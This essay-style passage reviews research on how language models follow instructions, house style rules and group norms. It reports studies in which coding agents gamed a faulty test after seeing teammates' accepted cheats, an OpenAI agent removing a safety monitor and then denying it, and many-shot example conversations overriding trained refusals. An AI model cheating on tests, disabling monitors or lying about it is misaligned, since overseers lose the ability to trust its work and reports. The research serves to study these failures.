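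IFEval soon became too easy. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that many models scored above 80 percent on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 kinds of rule rather than how to follow rules in general. They wrote 58 new kinds for a test called IFBench, one of which asks for twice as many statements as questions. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do. Researchers were still using both tests in August 2026.

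Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a small open model, Tülu 3, by having programs check its answers and rewarding it when it followed the rules. The training rules included IFEval's 25 kinds and 29 others, but none from IFBench:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench rules about words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench rules about sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |

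Practice on some rules evidently helps only partly with others. In a separate experiment, models that had practised with limits in a different range, such as 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models that had practised on 1 to 20. Someone who understood "at most *n* sentences" wouldn't need separate practice for small values of *n*.

The training also lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a model will struggle to obey the rule and still write a usable recipe. Many models prioritized the recipe, while those trained with the checking programs tended to prioritize the rule. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest rewarding answer quality as well as obedience. A magazine would want the same balance, because its comma rule shouldn't make readers think a sentence about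 four people is about two.

### Many rules at once

Real style guides contain hundreds of rules, and even a short one can be demanding. In *Editorial Alignment* (2026), an encyclopedia's editors worked through real editing tasks and condensed their standard into twelve rules for a model. One rule required the model to follow the encyclopedia's existing guidelines on matters such as abbreviations, which added a second document to follow. Another required it to avoid figurative or narrative language, which no short program can check.

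If a model follows each of twelve rules 95 percent of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all twelve in 54 percent of its answers. To reach 90 percent, it would have to follow each rule 99.1 percent of the time. Given prompts with up to five constraints, five older open models that Pyatkin and colleagues used to generate training examples satisfied every constraint in only 6 to 26 percent of their answers.

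Failures aren't completely independent, though. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measured how often an early open model, Mixtral 8x7B, followed various writing instructions together. Answers that used the requested tone were much more likely to use positive language (a correlation of 0.64). The link between positive language and backing up every claim was weaker (0.23). When successes cluster, a model follows all its rules more often than multiplying the individual success rates suggests. But the paper's list of correlations leaves out weak ones, so it may exaggerate how much successes cluster overall.

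A model also has to keep following a rule until the end of a text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a separate grade to replies that begin in the requested style and then revert to the model's default. Its grading is lenient, since a reply with one sentence in the wrong style still counts as a full match. That is sensible for a request to sound cheerful, but too lenient for a comma rule, which should be followed every time.

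### Dashes and banned words

Some habits have persisted despite direct instructions. Many users complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after they had told it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as a "small-but-happy win" that ChatGPT would now leave them out if users asked it to in their saved instructions. His announcement isn't a measurement, but it shows that OpenAI took years to make ChatGPT follow a simple rule reliably.

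To check whether a model obeys a ban on a word, a tester has to decide what counts as using it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), researchers gave models pairs of conflicting rules, such as to use a keyword at least twice and never to use it. Their program ignores the keyword inside quotation marks, so a model that wrote "I will avoid the word 'delve'" could still pass as obeying the ban. One unquoted use counts as following neither rule. An editor who had banned "delve" would count that single use as a violation and would also object to the sentence promising to avoid the word.

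### What an edit changes

Someone who asks a model for help with grammar is in effect also asking it to leave everything else alone. Abdulhai, White and colleagues tested how well models keep to such limits in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (March 2026). They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on each one.

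The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. They made five kinds of request, asking the models to improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar, complete the essay or expand on its ideas. For two of these, they report how much the models changed the frequency of pronouns and adjectives:

| Who revised, and how | Pronouns | Adjectives |
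|---|---|---|
| Students, using the comments | Usually under 5% change | Usually under 5% change |
| Models, general improvement | Down 40–60% | Up 57–90% |
| Models, necessary corrections only | Down 31–56% | Up 40–87% |

Asking models for only necessary corrections made surprisingly little difference. Grammatical errors rarely call for an extra adjective, so most of these additions must have come from the models' habits. Requests to complete or expand an essay changed its meaning most, but Abdulhai and colleagues found worrying shifts even when models were asked only to fix grammar, and they give an example in which the argument changed.

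One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to edit for grammar, the Claude model wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and still concluded that America was not ready. The student's sentence was informal but made sense. The model's version gives a reason that supports the opposite conclusion, and it drops the "perhaps".

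The experts' comments may partly explain these results. They covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to fix only the grammar was also given suggestions for other changes, and it may have tried to follow both the instruction and the comments. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models increased emotional language even more when the researchers left the comments out.

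General requests changed the vocabulary too. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix of words and 1 means no words in common, the students' own revisions usually scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The Claude model's revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. The models also raised the share of positive words by 37 to 54 percent and the share of negative words by 24 to 38 percent.

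In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily were 69 percent more likely than people without a chatbot to write an essay that took no side. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like the ones written without it. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so some heavy users may have had no strong opinion to begin with.

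### Errors that should stay

Sometimes a user wants the mistakes left in. A historian transcribing a soldier's letters needs to keep the soldier's spelling, and a teacher preparing an exercise on agreement needs "the key to the cabinets are" left uncorrected.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, invited researchers to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One winning entry, "resisting correction", told models to repeat exactly a sentence that contained a small mistake, such as a misspelling. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake.

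A likely reason is that larger models had learned the correct forms more firmly. Suppose a small model assigns the correct spelling 1,000 times the probability of a misspelling, and the instruction to copy multiplies the odds of the misspelling by 10,000. The model then copies the misspelling with odds of 10 to 1, or 91 percent of the time. If a larger model assigns the correct spelling 100,000 times the probability, the same instruction leaves odds of 1 to 10, and the model copies the misspelling only 9 percent of the time. The larger model does better only if the instruction also raises its odds by a much larger factor.

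The contest used models from before ChatGPT, so its scores are out of date, but researchers still test the conflict between instructions and habits. IFBench has a category for copying tasks, and *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is devoted to instructions that go against conventions models learned in training.

### Examples that break the rule

A task in the same contest asked models for a sequence that alternates between A and B but ends unexpectedly. After "A, B, A, B, A", the right answer was another A, but larger models tended to choose B, continuing the pattern despite the instruction to break it.

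A magazine could cause this problem by accident if it bans the serial comma but shows the tone it wants by pasting in old articles full of serial commas. In the earlier calculation, the odds against the comma were 100 to 1 with the instruction in place. If each comma in the samples multiplied the odds of another by 1.5, twelve would make the comma more likely than not. In practice, each additional example probably has less effect, so the number is only an illustration. The draft adds to the problem because it contains nearly 200 more of the serial commas that the model is supposed to remove.

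In 2024, Anthropic researchers filled prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more conversations they added, the more often models answered a harmful question themselves. The examples overrode refusals learned in training rather than a rule stated in the prompt, but they could override a stated rule in the same way.

It can be right to let an example override a rule. If a style guide bans the serial comma but a sample article keeps it in the title *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, the sample shows an exception that the guide's writer may have forgotten to mention. If the samples use the comma in ordinary lists, they are more likely to be out of date. In that case, a sensible freelancer would follow the written rule and ask about the samples, and a model could do the same.

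### How developers rank the sources

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to settle such conflicts in its Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave, which it reorganised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents faithfulness to human intent as one of five underlying values. Under the reorganised Spec, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of it.

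Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what both allow. If a magazine built an editing tool on GPT and banned the serial comma, a reporter using the tool couldn't override the ban unless the magazine had allowed it.

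OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to part of this change, pointing out that the material OpenAI cut as style included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he doesn't consider matters of style.

A model may infer some preferences from context, such as a preference for short sentences. But OpenAI doesn't want it to guess that a user would like a one-sided answer, so the user has to ask for one explicitly. Mowshowitz quotes a warning against both purely literal obedience and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't act as if they had already changed their mind.

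Anthropic addresses the same problem in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The company wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want the content changed. By that standard, a Claude model clearly made a mistake when it reversed the student's reason.

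The constitution generally favours judgment over strict rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to talk a model out of. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and Anthropic has found that training on even a narrow behaviour can affect the rest of a model's character. Askell and colleagues worry, for instance, that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. They therefore reserve strict rules mostly for cases where mistakes would be very serious or where people would have a strong incentive to manipulate the model.

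A house style doesn't fit that description, since a stray comma does almost no harm. It still needs a rule because its purpose is consistency. If a model used its judgment about the serial comma in each article, every choice might be defensible, but the magazine would still look careless.

Anthropic has Claude treat a business that uses it much as an employee treats a manager. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. In an example from Claude's constitution, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would comply. Claude should likewise follow a magazine's comma rules without being given a reason.

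Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between the Spec, which he reads as principles and rules for action, and the constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue. In ordinary editing, the two lead to much the same result. Under either, a model should remove the serial comma when the magazine's style requires it, but should ask before removing it from "her brothers, Tom, and Luis", because that could change who is being thanked.

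Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

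## Can a model learn a group's rules by watching its members?

A magazine can give a model its style guide, but most groups don't write down most of their rules. A new employee has to watch colleagues to learn whether people eat at their desks or copy the manager into every email. Language models face a similar problem when they work as agents, carrying out long tasks alongside people or other models.

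### Litter in a car park

A newcomer could learn two kinds of norm by watching a group. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. Only an injunctive norm sets a standard, so usage that goes against a descriptive norm is unusual but not necessarily incorrect.

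The two can conflict. Most people disapprove of littering, but a floor covered in rubbish shows that plenty of them do it. To test how the descriptive norm affects people, the researchers either cleaned the floor of a hospital car park or scattered it with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups. They also put a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car, and there were no bins. On the way to their cars, 139 visitors passed an assistant who either just walked by or dropped a handbill on the floor. This is how many visitors then threw their own handbill on the ground:

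| | Assistant walked by | Assistant dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 14% | 6% |
| Littered floor | 32% | 54% |

Overall, 41 percent littered when the floor was dirty and 11 percent when it was clean. Cialdini and colleagues think the falling handbill drew people's attention to the floor, and a clean floor then reminded them how few others littered. The decrease from 14 to 6 percent is weak evidence for this, since it compares seven people out of 50 with two out of 31. FORRT's *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings still affected littering, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop more.

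These visitors presumably knew before they arrived that people disapprove of littering, whereas a newcomer to an unfamiliar group has to infer what its members approve of.

### Children who see rules everywhere

Young children can infer a rule from a single action. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a broken snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The stranger gave no sign that this was the right way to handle the junk, but the children copied the action and protested when someone else did it differently. They didn't treat the action as a rule if the stranger had marked it as an accident.

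Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) call this tendency "promiscuous normativity" in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*. They consider the protests better evidence than the copying. A toddler who moves a pawn one square forward may be following a rule of chess or just pushing a piece of wood, but a child who tells a puppet "This is wrong!" is holding someone else to a standard.

Children also copy steps that achieve nothing. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, describe an experiment by Horner and Whiten, who showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. When the box was opaque, both copied every step. When it was transparent and they could see that some steps did nothing, the chimpanzees left those out, but the children still performed them.

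Psychologists disagree about why. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children mistake the useless steps for part of how the box works. Children in their study often kept copying despite time pressure and direct warnings. Schmidt and Rakoczy think more recent evidence shows that children see the steps as part of the proper procedure. Children skip them when the aim is to be efficient, and they object when someone else skips them in a conventional activity. A third possibility is that people copy everything at first and drop what turns out to be unnecessary. That would fit *Social Learning in the Real-World*, in which adults also copied useless steps without knowing they were in an experiment.

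Children seem to connect conformity with approval very early. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) found that the pupils of 11-month-olds showed surprise when a group excluded someone who had behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who hadn't. But we can't tell from surprise whether the infants thought the group had done something wrong or just something unexpected.

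Even at three, children may give approval little weight when they choose what to do. Turner and colleagues showed 44 children videos of four adults opening a box in a slow way and a fifth adult opening it in a quicker way. In one version, the group praised the fifth adult ("Yes, that's a great way to do it!"), and in another it criticised her. Each child then had a turn at three different boxes. On average, the children tried the slow method first on 2.91 boxes after the praise and 2.81 after the criticism. Each version had only 11 children, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and praise for the quick method didn't mean that the slow one was wrong.

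### "No response"

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can learn a group's rule from how the group treats it. In each debate, three models answered a difficult multiple-choice question, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. Two were copies of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and followed the group's rule from the start. The newcomer, Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, had to infer it from their replies. They replied only "No response." if its message broke the rule, but shared their reasoning if it complied, which helped it answer the questions.

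The researchers used 48 rules. They adapted 38 from IFEval, a test of instruction following. These included rules that a message must contain a check mark or have exactly three paragraphs. The other ten involved invented words. One required every message to begin with "gramblix", and another required "drendal" in place of "and". The rules were arbitrary, so the newcomer couldn't have learned them from its training text.

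Each run covered 50 questions, with three rounds of debate on each. The newcomer mostly watched the other two at first and always took part by the end.

Even with a record of its last ten debates, the newcomer rarely followed the rule and answered fewer than 30 percent of the questions correctly. Using Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model, didn't solve the problem.

Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a second model that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the group sees it. They tried four designs:

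- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match the group's past conversations.
- Infer + Edit describes the rule in a sentence or two and then applies the description.
- Contrastive compares the group's own messages with the newcomer's messages that got no answer.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe about the rule.

The modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, with the newcomer following the rule 61 percent of the time on average. The choice of model mattered a great deal. Infer + Edit reached 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B and only 6 percent with the smaller Qwen3 8B. The kind of rule mattered as well:

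| What the rule required | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Inserting an invented word, or placing one at the start or end | About 45% |
| Using a word at least a given number of times | 42% |
| Controlling the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| Replacing an ordinary word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

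Some of the low scores may be failures to carry out a rule that the module had correctly identified. One rule required replacing every "and" in a message with "drendal", so a single miss broke the rule, and the average for that rule was 15 percent. Other results suggest that the modules hadn't identified the rule at all. Using Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but it followed an otherwise identical rule requiring "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time.

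Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a separate component for learning norms, but the modules also had more helpful instructions. The newcomer's prompt told it to debate constructively and to find ways of restarting the discussion if the others wouldn't engage, but didn't mention that the group might have a rule. The Infer + Edit prompt said that some agents followed certain criteria and gave unhelpful responses to anyone who didn't. The Contrastive prompt suggested looking for required symbols or wording. Memory alone may therefore have failed because nothing prompted the newcomer to look for a rule. Needing a hint would still be a weakness, since people who shun a newcomer don't usually explain that they are enforcing a norm.

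### Copying the habits too

In real groups, members do some things that no rule requires, so Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that the group didn't enforce. Suppose the rule requires a lightning-bolt symbol, and one member also adds a star. The other member never uses a star and still gets answers, so the star can't be required. The newcomer could confirm this by sending a message with a lightning bolt and no star.

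The models were bad at this kind of elimination. Modules that followed the rule better also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. In one run where the rule was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It also assigned them functions, such as using the star for secondary points in lists.

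Direct Edit was prompted to make the draft consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, and those patterns included the habits, which makes its copying less surprising. The Contrastive module is a fairer test because it was prompted to find the minimal rule that would explain why the group answered some messages and not others. Both it and the Theory of Mind module still copied the habits, though somewhat less than Direct Edit did.

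Copying everything can be a sensible policy if it has no drawback and missing a rule means exclusion. The researchers added a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A sonnet runs to about 110 words, so a newcomer that copied one would use more than half its limit before starting on the question. The researchers told both the newcomer and the modules about the limit.

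Accuracy and rule-following both dropped steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. Both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules. The drops were largest in the combinations where the model had copied most before, which Wynn and colleagues take as a sign that the models were still copying. They contrast this with children, who copy fewer useless steps when copying puts them at a disadvantage. But the children that Lyons and colleagues studied often couldn't stop copying even after a warning, so the contrast may be less sharp.

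The newcomer was a very small model, and the detailed comparison of modules used three models well below the strongest available in 2026. Larger models might do the elimination better. The rules were also artificial. They could be harder to learn than real ones because they had no purpose that a model could use to guess them, and nobody ever said anything like "that should be whom". But they could also be easier, because the members didn't break their own rule and refused to answer whenever the newcomer broke it, while someone learning English from ordinary conversation has neither advantage.

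### A cheat in the record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), the group's members broke a rule that was in every agent's instructions. The paper reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. Vaid specified the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

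Only 7 percent of agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most, cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

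That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because teams in which nobody had cheated may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. The team instructions also made a difference before anyone had seen a cheat. They included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and when Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A cleaner experiment kept everything else fixed and varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

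| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat produced most of the increase. But Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This difference between models may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

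Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted correct code. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, versus 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a visible cheat doesn't always spread.

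Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which suggests that the earlier conversation was sustaining the cheating.

### What a rejection shows

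Hart identified a group's rules partly by what its members criticise, so a "rejected" label could teach the agents that cheating was wrong. Agents copied a cheat much less often when it was labelled rejected in the record than when it was labelled accepted, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. But most agents still copied a rejected cheat.

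This may say as much about the labels as about the agents. A sanction, meaning a response that penalizes a violation, is evidence of a norm only if it falls more often on violations than on acceptable conduct. Suppose a group penalizes a share *v* of violations and a share *c* of acceptable acts. Seeing it penalize an act multiplies the odds that the act was a violation by

*v* / *c*

Sanctions can be rare and still be strong evidence. If the police fined one in 1,000 speeding drivers, and mistakenly fined one in a million drivers who kept to the limit, a fine would make the odds that someone had been speeding 1,000 times higher. In the debates with "gramblix", *v* was 1 and *c* was 0, so a refusal was proof of a violation.

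In Vaid's teams, the automatic labels rejected honest code, which always failed the faulty test, and accepted cheats. An agent that learned the group's norms only from these labels would conclude that honest work was the violation. Relabelling cheats as rejected wouldn't correct this, because honest solutions were rejected too. Both *v* and *c* would then be 1, and the agent couldn't use the label to tell which solutions broke a rule.

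An AI reviewer that read the code could do better, since it could recognize cheats and reject them for that reason. In one experiment it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw those cheats, 34 percent cheated, which is still a lot given that both the instructions and the reviewer had condemned cheating.

### Permission or a method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The agent may take the accepted cheat as permission, because it shows what the group tolerates, or the agent may just be learning a method it hadn't found for itself.

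The label's effect supports the first explanation, because the method stays the same when the label changes. Agents also often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying, though a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a probe trained to detect permission to cheat scored the accepted cheat higher than the same cheat without labels (0.49 versus 0.35), but the margins of error overlap.

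Agents copied rejected cheats, which supports the second explanation. So does a test in which agents working alone saw an unattributed cheat that worked. The number of agents who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60, and saying that the cheat came from an accepted teammate made no difference. But that is still far below the rates in teams, so seeing a method that works doesn't seem to be enough to explain them.

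The agents may also have learned from "Accepted" how to succeed, without learning that anyone approved. A student who learns that the examiner only checks final answers may stop showing working, even though the teacher still wants to see it. The sentence about passing the visible tests could have had this effect, since it described the grading and didn't mention cheating. If so, the agents were responding to a reward, and the experiment shows less about how they learn norms.

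In another variation, a header labeled the record as a description of what teammates had done, for information only. This made the difference between a descriptive and a normative claim explicit, but 80 percent of gpt-4.1 agents still cheated, compared with 86 percent without the header. The examples may have outweighed the instruction, as old articles full of serial commas might outweigh a rule against using them.

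Explicit objections worked better, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. When a record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut this to 18. In a separate experiment with a second warning, 2 of 80 agents cheated. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated even after a warning. A warning also had little effect if it appeared as a note in the record, where agents might not have given it much attention.

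Vaid had a model write these warnings from a fixed prompt, so they don't show that agents would object without being asked. Wynn and colleagues didn't test whether their newcomer, after learning to write "gramblix", would refuse to answer another newcomer who didn't. By Schmidt and Rakoczy's standard, such a refusal would be much better evidence that it had learned a norm. Some agents in a 2026 case study that Vaid cites came closer to a child's protest when they reported a cheat to the rest of their research team, though they had no means of stopping it. But they may have learned to disapprove of cheating during training rather than from watching the team.
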